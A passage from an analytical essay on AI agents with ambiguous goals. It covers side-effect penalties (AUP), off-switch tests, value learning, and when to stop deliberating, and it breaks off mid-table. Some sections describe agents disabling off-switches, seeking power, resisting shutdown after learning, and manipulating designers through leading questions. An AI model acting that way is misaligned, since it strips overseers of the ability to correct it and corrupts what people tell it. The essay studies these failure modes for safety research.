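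| AUP, penalising losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction from the start | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The Correction test shows the effect of penalising gains as well as losses. The variant that penalised only losses disabled the switch, because staying on reduced none of its abilities. Model-free AUP also failed, but because it compares acting with doing nothing for only one step. For an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, at the discount rate of 0.996 used in these tests, disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step, so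 the penalty is only 1. The planning agent looks further ahead, to a point where an agent that had done nothing would already be off, and finds a difference of 250.

The table is weaker evidence that goals are a better measure than states. Relative reachability is a special case of AUP in which each auxiliary goal is to reach one state and only losses count. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it compared each action with doing nothing at that step and penalised gains as well as losses. AUP's clearer advantage is that it needs less computation, since it learns only one set of values for each auxiliary goal instead of comparing all pairs of states.

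A few auxiliary goals may be enough, as five random ones sufficed in Options. If the attainable utilities of different goals were unrelated, we would expect to draw an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "do not wedge the crate". Turner and colleagues conclude that these utilities are correlated. A wedged crate puts many states out of reach, so every goal that gives some of those states a high reward becomes harder to achieve.

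### One auxiliary goal in a larger world

The five grids have only dozens of states. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife takes its rules from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns rewards for creating grey cells or removing red ones. Green cells don't affect the reward. The researchers measured side effects by how much the final pattern of green cells differed from the one that would have developed without the agent.

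Random rewards for billions of separate states would be far too hard to learn, so the researchers let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each view of the game into a single number. They used that number as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to increase it, then trained on its real task with the AUP penalty. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

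| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward compared with the unpenalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Create cells, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Create cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove cells | about 75% | about equal |

A simpler penalty, on every difference from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of these tasks but always earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, that agent wandered about and usually earned nothing. AUP left the agent freer because it penalises reversible changes only lightly. If the agent can travel between two states in at most $k$ steps in either direction, its attainable utility for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most

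$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma} = 1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.97$, the rate used in SafeLife, the difference for states three steps apart is at most 2.9, while losing everything could make a difference of up to 33.

The success of a single auxiliary goal fits the claim that goals are correlated, but other results complicate it. Four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one, although adding goals had helped in the small grids, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. An auxiliary reward made from a random combination of pixels cut side effects by 48% when new cells appeared at random, but only slightly in the other tasks. The researchers suspect that the penalty may have helped the agent learn its task, which would explain why it sometimes earned more. They tested the agents mainly in the worlds used for training, so the table doesn't show how well the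 learned caution would transfer to new ones.

The strength of the penalty matters here too, since the SafeLife agent stopped moving at higher values of $\lambda$. *RLVP* (2026), a study of penalties in training, reports that agents trained on a penalty with no reward for the outcome similarly stopped completing tasks in every run. The study calls this the inaction trap and recommends keeping the task reward as the main signal.

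*HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether a language-model agent will avoid side effects when nobody has added a penalty for them. The agent must spend fuel to avoid killing animals, and its instructions never mention the harm. The benchmark distinguishes how much a model will give up to prevent harm from its statements about animals. This makes it closer to AUP than a questionnaire would be, because AUP also makes the agent give up some reward to avoid a loss.

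### If the right goal becomes known later

AUP began as a practical rule. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) asked what an agent should do if it can learn nothing about its true goal until its designer reveals it. A taxi driver without a passenger has this problem, and may wait where they can quickly reach many likely customers.

Suppose the designer reveals the goal with probability $p$ at each step, whatever the agent does. Until then, the agent should act as if the reward for being in state $s$ were

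$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,E[R(s)] + p\,E[V_R^*(s)],$$

with future rewards discounted by $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $E$ averages over the possible goals $R$, weighted by the agent's credences, and $V_R^*(s)$ is the attainable utility for goal $R$ from state $s$. The first term rewards the agent for doing well by its present credences. The second rewards it for being well placed when the answer arrives, and has the same form as the value of a menu.

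Turner and colleagues show that the agent's problem is equivalent to maximising its average reward minus a penalty for lost attainable utility, weighted by $p/(1-p)$. The weight rises with $p$, so an agent that expects an answer soon should protect its options more strongly than one that will probably never get an answer. If $p$ is zero, the agent should act on its present credences, just as the archive agent should shred if it has nothing more to learn.

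The result supports the idea behind AUP rather than its exact formula. In the derived penalty, gains offset losses, whereas AUP penalises both. AUP penalises gains to keep the agent correctable, but penalising them is unnecessary in this model because the agent can't prevent the designer from revealing the goal.

Turner and colleagues also tested AUP on goals that neither it nor an unpenalised agent had seen. Each agent acted for ten steps in the Options or Damage world. The researchers then scored it on a new goal by adding the reward from those steps to the most it could achieve afterwards. Across 1,000 random goals in Options, the AUP agent did better on 780, with a median advantage of 10.27. In Damage, it did better on only 493, and the median difference was −0.03. The researchers do not know why the results differ between the two worlds.

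When the new goal was to finish the task without the side effect, AUP's advantage was 472 in Options and 495 in Damage, as expected, since its designers intended it to pass those tests. When they reversed that goal to make the side effect desirable, the AUP agent scored only 2 points lower than the unpenalised agent in Options and 20 points lower in Damage. It had kept both a goal and its opposite attainable, as an agent with conflicting interpretations needs to do. The Damage result shows that keeping both attainable does not guarantee an advantage on arbitrary goals.

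### Using rival interpretations as auxiliary goals

An agent with an ambiguous goal can use the candidate interpretations as its auxiliary goals instead of random ones. Suppose the archive agent has one auxiliary goal of preserving content and another of preserving originals. Each has an attainable utility of 1 while the papers are in place. Scanning and then shredding the papers leaves the first utility at 1 but reduces the second to 0. Dividing the penalty of 1 by the scale of 2 gives a scaled penalty of 1/2.

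Suppose the task reward for freeing the space is 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.67$, shredding the papers is worth 0.4 − 0.67 × 0.5, or about 0.07, so the agent shreds them. With $\lambda = 1$, shredding is worth −0.1, so the agent leaves the papers alone.

Now suppose somebody adds nine more content goals, such as preserving the text as page images, as searchable text or in a particular file format. Scanning satisfies all of them, so the penalty is still 1, but the scale is now 11. The scaled penalty falls to 1/11, and the agent shreds unless $\lambda$ is above 4.4, even though the papers and its evidence about what "record" means are unchanged. With $\lambda$ as high as 4.4, the agent would also refuse any task worth 1 that closed off more than about 23% of the agent's total attainable utility.

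The agent can avoid this by weighting each goal by its credence, as the formula for a goal revealed later requires. The ten content goals then have a total credence of 0.7, which would stay the same if they were divided further, and the originals goal has 0.3. The stakes also matter, because losing the originals might be worse than losing the content. The table shows how these choices affect the decision.

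| Auxiliary goals | Scaled penalty for shredding | Decision at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| One content goal and one originals goal, equal weights | 0.50 | Keep |
| Ten content goals and one originals goal, equal weights | 0.09 | Shred |
| Content goals sharing 0.7, originals goal 0.3 | 0.30 | Shred |
| Same credences, but the originals goal has twice the utility | 0.46 | Keep |

Weighting by credence solves the counting problem only if the agent has credences and can compare utilities across interpretations. The last two rows have the same credences but lead to different decisions. Sadowski's argument implies that we couldn't tell from an agent keeping the papers whether it considers the originals reading likely or merely important.

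Another way to avoid the problem is to never trade lost options for task reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) weights a version of AUP so far above the task reward that no task reward can make up for a loss that counts. The archive agent would then keep the papers whether it had one content goal or ten. But it would also refuse any act that damaged even one of its auxiliary goals, so a goal about undisturbed dust could again stop it from opening a box.

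Nayebi also extends AUP to an agent that is unsure what state the world is in. The penalty compares each auxiliary goal's expected value before and after an action, averaged over the states the agent considers possible. A gain in one possible state can therefore cancel a loss in another. The extension covers uncertainty about where the papers are, for example, but not about what the word "record" means.

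Weighting also doesn't determine the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) raises $\lambda$ after an observed harm and lowers it otherwise, but this works only if somebody can recognise the harm when it happens.

AUP also considers each auxiliary goal separately. Suppose an archive has enough money to conserve its originals or to maintain its scans, but not both. Either goal is fully attainable on its own, so AUP measures no loss in either. This is fine if exactly one interpretation is right, but if the designers wanted both, the agent needs a third auxiliary goal that combines them.

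### Goals that the method does not protect

Random auxiliary goals protect an unknown goal only if the same events tend to help or hinder both. This correlation can be weak in a large world. For example, a patient agent might be able to reach $N$ states and stay in any of them. If a goal gives each state a random reward between 0 and 1, the agent's long-run reward per step is the highest reward among those states. This maximum averages $N/(N+1)$ over random goals. Losing half the states reduces the average from 0.91 to 0.83 when the agent starts with ten, but has almost no effect when it starts with a million.

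In the room with a hundred vases, relative reachability penalised the first broken vase heavily. An agent with these random goals would lose little from the break, because it could almost always still reach a combination that scored nearly as well. A goal that required all the vases to be intact would become impossible, but a goal like that is very unlikely to be drawn at random.

If an agent working in an archive has auxiliary goals that concern only the content of records, shredding scanned papers doesn't affect its ability to achieve any of them, so the penalty is zero. A large set of random goals might include many about shelf space, room temperature and the arrangement of boxes, and losing a unique photograph would affect few of these, even if people value the photograph most.

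The agent also can't protect something that its model does not represent. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to change chosen features of their environment while penalising changes to all the others. This broadly protects the listed features, but nothing else. If a model has one variable for a document and does not distinguish originals from printouts, no auxiliary goal written in that model can reward keeping an original, no matter how many goals are drawn from it.

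An agent's model can also include the right objects but leave out some effects of its actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes work on agents using software tools whose interfaces don't show all their effects. It cites a finding that leading agents repeated an instruction to change stored data in 56–74% of episodes in which the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. In that work, labels that let a service recognise a repeated request cut the rate from 28% to 4%. A penalty on lost options could not have achieved this reduction by itself, because an agent that doesn't know its first attempt may have succeeded can't calculate what a second one will change.

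Including effects on people's options in the model is harder still, because those options belong to somebody else.

### Whose options the agent preserves

The attainable utilities in AUP measure what the agent could achieve, so an agent that keeps its own options open may acquire more control than anybody intended. Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that, in a range of environments, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open and avoid being switched off. An ambiguous goal could strengthen this incentive, since the agent might want resources for every interpretation.

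The formal model in which the agent learns its goal later has the same weakness when its assumptions don't hold. In the model, the designer can always tell the agent its goal, but Turner and colleagues warn that a real agent might prevent people from correcting it or move too far away for them to reach it.

Penalising gains partly answers the objection, as the Correction test showed, so there is reason to be wary of versions that don't. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), for example, penalises an agent only for losses, averaged over several imagined sets of values. That should discourage the agent from damaging its surroundings, but the 2019 results suggest that it might not stop the agent from disabling an off-switch. Turner does not claim that AUP reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

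An agent can also take options away from people without changing its own. Suppose the archive agent locks the papers in a vault that only it can open. It can still preserve the content and the originals, so its ability to achieve either auxiliary goal doesn't change and the AUP penalty is zero. But historians can no longer read the papers. Nayebi handles one important case by ranking people's access to the off-switch separately, above AUP. This does not protect access to the papers or any other human option that nobody has listed.

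A more general reply is to measure what other people or agents can achieve. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add a term to the agent's reward when it finishes its task:

$$\alpha \sum_V P(V)\,V(s').$$

Here $s'$ is the state in which the agent leaves the world, and each $V$ is a possible account of how valuable that state will be to others. $P(V)$ is the probability of that account, and $\alpha$ is the weight the agent gives to others. The agent does not need to know exactly who will come after it or what they will be able to do.

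In one experiment, two agents each had to make a box in a factory with only one key. Both agents acted at the same time, so the researchers used a version of the method in which an agent shares in the other's rewards as they arrive. The table shows the rewards when the first agent gave its own rewards a weight of 1.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
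|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| More than 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the first agent had almost no concern for the second, it left with the key. Returning the key lost the first agent only 1 point and spared the second a loss of 90, so a weight of just over 1/90 on the second agent's points was enough to make the first return it. With a weight above 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, which shifted 8 points to the second without increasing the total.

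Considering others does not settle whose options should take priority. In another example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path runs through the second agent's garden. If the first agent gives the owner moderate weight, it walks around the garden. If it gives the owner much more weight, it spends 50 to build a fence, which protects the garden but forces the third agent to take the longer path too.

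Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents may measure rewards on very different scales, and that they have not shown how to obtain a realistic set of value functions. The weights in the archive table raise the same two problems, but here they apply across people as well as interpretations. An agent may also have a reason never to finish if it expects to be penalized at the end for its effect on others. The researchers prove that this cannot happen if every step reduces the agent's reward, future rewards count as much as immediate ones, and the agent has some way of acting that is certain to finish.

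A designer could go further and make human options the goal itself. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes an AI system that tries to increase people's long-term ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In one case, the system can provide a pill that would put a person into a permanent coma, and it does so only if it believes that the person is sufficiently rational and very unlikely to take it. Withholding the pill protects the choices the person could make while awake, but removes the choice to take it. Someone who objects to losing that choice gives it a value that a general measure of future power does not capture.

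Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, instead bases a rule on harm to the people an agent affects. In one small simulation, people ask for water that may be poisoned, and the agent has two steps to help. When the water is poisoned, serving it is harmful, and if the agent does its own task first, it has too little time left to replace the water and serve it. The rule therefore allows the agent only to replace the water immediately. This protects the person's chance of getting help, regardless of how it affects the agent's own options.

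But Balogh's designers specify in advance what counts as harm. The archive agent could use such a rule to protect a reader who needs a file tomorrow, because locking the file away would harm that reader under either interpretation of "record". Before it could use the rule to decide whether a scan is an adequate replacement, it would have to decide whether losing the original is a harm.

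## Whether evidence can show which interpretation is correct

Waiting is worthwhile only if the agent can learn more about which interpretation is correct. In the earlier calculation, the archive agent gained 5 by waiting because it was certain to find out what "record" meant. A real agent would have to rely on an old memo, a designer's answer or the habits of past archivists, and any of these can mislead. "Record" may also have no single correct meaning in the new ontology.

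An agent that is unsure how to interpret its goal may be unsure which ontology is true, what the people who wrote the goal meant or would endorse, or whether any fact determines the correct interpretation. Measurements can give evidence about the ontology, for example by showing how much of a document a scan captures. The writers' drafts, answers to questions and past choices can give evidence about what they wanted. It is harder to test whether any fact determines the correct interpretation, but one sign is whether well-informed people who share the writers' purposes eventually agree on one.

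### Evidence about the world

Learning the true ontology may not reveal which interpretation is correct, as the corridor example showed. De Blanc suggests that a designer could instead use a single model that gives utilities for only some states, and have the agent extend them to the rest. But the agent would still need a rule for doing this, and it can't get that rule by measuring the corridor.

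Evidence about the world can still make it unnecessary to choose between interpretations. If tests showed that the archive's scans were illegible, shredding the papers would be wrong under both interpretations.

An agent can wait a long time without getting evidence that shows which interpretation is correct. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies agents that hold credences over several causal models, choose the best act according to those credences, and update on what they observe. Such an agent can reach a steady state, in which the results of its act fit its beliefs and it has no reason to change the act or the beliefs. In the paper's example, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. The tribe never misses a day, so every sunrise fits the belief. Similarly, an archive agent that believed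 papers rot unless someone turns them every week could turn them for decades without learning that the work was pointless.

The agents in this model also do not anticipate evidence that none of their current models can explain. When they calculate the value of waiting, they leave out the chance of discovering an ontology they have not thought of. They may therefore undervalue waiting, but they have no obvious way to work out by how much.

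### A test that is sometimes wrong

Suppose the archive agent can spend the first period on a test that identifies the right reading with probability $q$, whichever reading that is. It shreds the papers if the result is "content" and keeps them if the result is "originals". With the same payoffs as before, waiting for the test is worth

$$-1 + 0.7 \times 10q - 0.3 \times 20(1-q) = 13q - 7.$$

Shredding at once is worth 1, so waiting is better only if the test is right more than 8/13 (about 62%) of the time.

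| Accuracy of the test | Value of waiting for it | Gain over shredding now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

A test with an accuracy below 7/13 (about 0.54) would never change the agent's decision. Even after an "originals" result, its credence in the content reading would stay above two thirds, the point at which shredding breaks even. Between 7/13 and 8/13, the test would improve the decision, but the gain would be smaller than the loss of 1 from waiting.

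Many tests are better at detecting one reading than the other. Suppose the agent searches the designers' letters for an instruction to keep originals. If the designers cared about originals, the search finds one with probability $b$; if they did not, there is none to find. As with an answer that may come too late, waiting is then worth $6b$ and beats shredding at once if $b$ is above one sixth. Even a search that would miss the instruction four times out of five is worth making, because finding it would prevent a loss of 20 and finding nothing would not change what the agent does.

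These figures depend on the agent knowing how accurate its test is. Measuring that accuracy requires cases where the right interpretation is already known, such as other unclear instructions that the same designers later explained.

### Asking the person whose values matter

The most direct way to test an interpretation of an agent's values is to ask the agent. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a model called the Off-Switch Game to argue that an AI system unsure of a person's preferences has a reason to let that person overrule it. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines this argument using an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

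Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice has a 60% chance of approving, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

This assumes that Alice's answer always matches her interests. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether or not the booking is good for her. A booking that is bad for her costs her 20 on average, so asking is worth

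$$0.6 \times 30(1-e) - 0.4 \times 20e = 18 - 26e.$$

If she errs more than 4/13 of the time, or about 31%, Rob does better by booking without asking. A more confident Rob would tolerate far fewer errors. Neth considers a case where the utility lies between −10 and 90. Booking is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so an error rate above about 1.2% makes asking the worse choice.

Neth also distinguishes deferring to Alice, where Rob must do what she says, from learning from her, where Rob hears her answer and still chooses for itself. Learning from her would never leave Rob worse off on average. But at an error rate of 2% in the second case, Rob would book the hotel even after she refused, so the value of information doesn't always give it a reason to defer.

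The argument for considering evidence also depends on assumptions. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation, but his proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its credences correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may prefer not to see the evidence, because it could be misleading. The earlier claim that waiting and learning is never worse than waiting without learning depends on the same assumptions.

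Another objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, is that Rob has no reason to ask once it has nothing more to learn. Suppose Rob has studied Alice's past bookings and narrowed her utility down to between 4 and 16. Booking is still worth 10, but asking is now worth 10 too, or less if the answer might be wrong. An agent that expects to reach this point may resist being switched off now so that it can act on what it learns later.

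This would be harmless if Rob were guaranteed to learn what Alice wants. But if Rob started with the wrong assumptions about how her words relate to her wishes, more evidence could make it confident of something false, and it might dismiss her protests as errors. Neth points out that the Off-Switch Game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. If people's answers can mislead, designers have to get the agent's initial credences right instead, which is presumably just as hard. People who want an agent to stop when told, even after it has finished learning, need a rule that does not depend on the value of information. Nayebi offers one such rule, which ranks access to the off-switch above other goals.

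### Preferences and mistakes

When the people who set a goal are dead or out of reach, an agent can study what they did. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function from behaviour, but they need an assumption about how people's desires lead to their actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much the inferred reward function depends on that assumption.

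They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases. An observer who knows the person's policy $\pi$ completely still knows only that $p(R) = \pi$. Any reward function fits, because there is always a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward. Take an archivist who never throws any papers away:

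| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Fairly rational, with ordinary human biases | Values the papers, or what is written on them |
| Picks the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the archivist in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Picks the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the archivist in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Acts this way regardless of the reward | 0 for everything |

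A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a description. The interpretations in the last three rows are simple by this measure, because a program needs only a few extra steps to build them from the behaviour itself. The interpretation in the first row needs a detailed account of human bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price somebody will pay, and why the shift seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine.

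Each explanation also has a counterpart that reverses both the planner and the reward and is about equally simple. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish an archivist who wants to save papers from one who wants to destroy them but always does the opposite of what would achieve that.

The proofs assume a programming language in which these operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic explanation is never among the simplest, and they support this with informal arguments. They think learning values may still be possible. People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest building them into the agent.

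For the archive, we might assume that the designers were not trying to defeat their own purposes. We would need a similar assumption to learn from their spoken answers, since speaking is also behaviour. Assuming this about the designers rules out the absurd explanations, but a sensible archivist who keeps papers might still value either the originals or their content.

### Choices that never separated the readings

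Even a correct account of how people choose can leave their goal ambiguous. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what unlimited amounts of various kinds of data would still leave unknown. They treat a data source as a function $f$ of the reward function. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no amount of that data can distinguish $R_1$ from $R_2$. The ambiguity is harmless if both reward functions lead to the same result in the intended use.

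Potential shaping, for example, gives each state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$ and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole course of events, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the same policies remain optimal. An agent that only has to act well in the old environment can ignore the difference.

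Other ambiguities matter more when the environment changes. Behaviour gives no information about rewards for changes that nobody could bring about. Before archivists could copy documents, they could keep the text of a file only by keeping the paper. Their careful storage is therefore consistent with both readings of "record", and observing more of it would not show which is correct.

Chance can hide a difference in the same way. Suppose archivists can pay 3 to treat a decaying file that would otherwise be lost. Half the time the treatment saves the sheets but washes out the ink, and half the time it destroys the sheets but leaves a good transcript. Archivists who value the sheets at 10 and the text at 0 would expect a benefit of 5 and pay for the treatment. So would archivists with the opposite values. A new treatment that always saves the text and destroys the sheets would be worth 10 to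 the second group and nothing to the first, but the archivists' past decisions can't show which group they belong to.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the data leave this kind of ambiguity, and an action's possible results have different probabilities in the new environment than in the old one. The learned reward for that action can then have any average value. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, as they do in the example. It applies directly to changes in the environment rather than in the agent's model of it. But a new ontology often reveals options that the old one did not include, so the same problem arises.

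Rawat and Rust (2026) give a similar warning in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods from economics and machine learning. Under the usual model of noisy choice, an observer can always explain behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses it. That reward is usually wrong, and it can give wrong predictions when circumstances change. Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state. If they are mistaken, the model still fits the data perfectly, so they cannot detect the error from the data.

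The survey also reports more encouraging results. Some predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the observed behavior. Cao and colleagues also proved in 2021 that observing an agent in two environments can determine its rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in the two. The archive agent should therefore look for occasions when the two readings called for different choices, since one such decision could be more informative than years of routine storage. For example, it could find out whether the designers ever paid to repair originals they had already copied.

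The agent also needs to know how strong the designers' preferences were, because its decision depends on the sizes of the gain and the loss. Perfect comparisons show only which option is better. But if people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, their error rate also shows how far apart the options are. The agent can infer this only if it has the right model of how people make mistakes.

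People's choices reveal less about their values while they are still learning what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can find that person's best option by predicting that they will repeat their last choice. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much they value the other options. For example, a film viewer who settles on thrillers might find comedies almost as good, or might find them unbearable. The paper does prove that an observer can recover these values if the person's own estimates of the rewards become accurate and they keep choosing with a known kind of noise.

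Behaviour depends on beliefs as well as values. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that knows exactly how two treatments affect patients. Observers want to predict which treatment it would choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit everything the observers have seen. In one, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of these patients and the second in 80%. In the other, the rates are 80% and 40%. The observers therefore can't tell which treatment the AI would prefer, even though they know its goal. In other cases, the same method can rule out some choices.

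A designer who once shredded a paper file after it was scanned might have cared only about the text, or might have believed that another library held the original.

### When no fact settles the reading

The designers may never have had a view about originals and copies. They might still have given an answer if asked, but it could have depended on how the question was put. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements about their own values change with the order of the questions. If the designers' answer would have changed in a similar way, there may be several answers they would have endorsed and no fact about which is right.

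The choice might also be one that no information can settle. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. Even if he could have predicted the results of both choices exactly, he might have found neither better. Philosophers call two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good.

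The usual way to detect this is the small-improvement test. Suppose the designers have no preference between keeping the originals and keeping cheaper scans, and we then make the scans slightly cheaper still. If the two options had been equally good, the designers would now prefer the scans. If they still have no preference, the options were not equal. But the designers may just be unsure which option is better, so we should repeat the test once they have all the relevant information. Some philosophers hold that all hard choices are cases of uncertainty, but Wang and most others in the field disagree.

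The archive agent could never discover such a case from its own calculations, because we assumed that it could compare the outcomes when we gave them values of 10 and −20. An agent could instead list every option that it can't improve on in one respect without doing worse in another, but this wouldn't identify hard choices either. The list could include both preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake, though nobody finds it hard to choose between them.

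If no fact settles which interpretation is correct, the agent has nothing to discover, so waiting for a discovery has no quasi-option value. The agent could instead choose by flipping a coin. Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that a coin flip is acceptable when the options are uncertain, incomparable or indeterminate, but that being "on a par" never justifies a coin flip. Options are on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. Wang would allow an arbitrary choice for something minor, such as a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, but not for a choice as serious as the student's.

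Chang's claim about uncertainty seems too broad. She compares uncertain options to two closed boxes, but the archive agent has some idea of what is in each box and may be able to look inside before choosing.

Waiting can still be useful when there is no correct interpretation to discover, because it may give people time to choose one. Wang argues that people can often resolve a hard choice by deliberating, even without learning new facts. The consultation on wills in England and Wales may have worked partly in this way, since the government had to gather facts and also decide how much weight to give historical value.

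Suppose people will choose the content reading with probability 0.7 and the originals reading with probability 0.3, and the agent treats their choice as binding. Waiting is then worth 6, the same as if the agent were going to discover which reading is correct. But this assumes that shredding the papers now would count as a loss of 20 if people later chose the originals reading. An agent that cared only about what "record" already meant would have no reason to count that loss.

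Evidence can also narrow the options. Wang describes a study that simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers across the United States. The researchers could rule out any policy that did worse than another in some respect and no better in any. They left the choice among the rest to the policy community, because it depended on how to weigh deaths against unequal access.

### Influencing the answer

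An agent that will act on an answer may have a reason to influence it. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) points out that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has values while it is learning new ones, and those values can give it a reason to manipulate the process.

Suppose the archive agent can ask the designers either a neutral question or a leading one. The neutral question will reveal the right reading, but they will answer the leading question with "content" 95% of the time, whatever they originally meant. The agent loses 1 by waiting in either case, and gains 10 if it ends up free to shred the papers.

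| How the agent treats the answer | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| As settling what the goal is | 6 | 8.5 |
| As evidence about what the designers meant | 6 | 0 |

An agent that lets the answer define its goal prefers the leading question, because that question makes the more rewarding goal more likely. An agent that treats the answer as evidence doesn't have this reason. The leading question gets the same answers whichever reading is correct, so the agent would learn nothing and its credence would stay at 0.7. More generally, an agent that updates correctly can't expect any question to raise its credence, on average, in the reading it would prefer.

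Armstrong reports a full solution for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but warns that this design may be too restrictive. Treating answers as evidence protects the process only if the agent understands how its wording affects people. If it mistakes its leading question for a neutral one, it will take the answer "content" as confirmation.

This safeguard is not available when there is no earlier fact to discover, because the designers' answer then creates the correct interpretation. That puts the agent in the first row of the table. Someone other than the agent would have to ask the question, or the agent's score would have to be independent of the answer.

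An agent can also influence people without asking them anything. Neth notes that Rob might have a reason to change Alice's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining such manipulation as pushing people into situations where they act very badly by the standard of their own reward function. But to apply that definition, we would already need to know what those people value.

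## When to stop deliberating and commit

Even when evidence can distinguish between interpretations, an agent has to decide how much to collect. The archive agent has so far had one waiting period and at most one test. In practice, it could always open another box of letters or question another retired designer, so it needs a stopping rule for when to end the inquiry and commit.

The theory of optimal stopping compares two quantities at each point. One is the value of the best decision the agent could make now. The other is the expected value of going on, which includes being able to stop at any later point. The agent should continue while the second is larger. If $p$ is its credence in the content reading, $S(p)$ the value of the best decision at that credence, $c$ the cost of a test and $p'$ the credence after the test, then

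$$V(p) = \max\{S(p),\; -c + E\,V(p')\}.$$

### Wald's two boundaries

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a rule for when to stop gathering evidence in quality control. An inspector choosing between two hypotheses about a batch of goods examines items one at a time, without fixing the number in advance. After each item, she calculates how many times more probable the results so far are under the first hypothesis than under the second. She accepts the first hypothesis if this ratio rises above an upper limit and the second if it falls below a lower limit. Otherwise she examines another item. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average.

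Suppose the archive agent can run any number of tests. Each is right 80% of the time, whichever reading is correct, and the tests err independently. A "content" result multiplies the odds on the content reading by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and an "originals" result divides them by 4. The odds start at 7 to 3, so they are $\tfrac{7}{3} \times 4^d$ when content results outnumber originals results by $d$, regardless of the number of tests or their order.

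Each test costs 1, because the papers stay in place for another period. With the same payoffs as before, shredding is worth $30p - 20$ and keeping the papers for good is worth 0. The best rule is then:

| Lead of content results | Credence in content | Value of deciding now | Value of testing again | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
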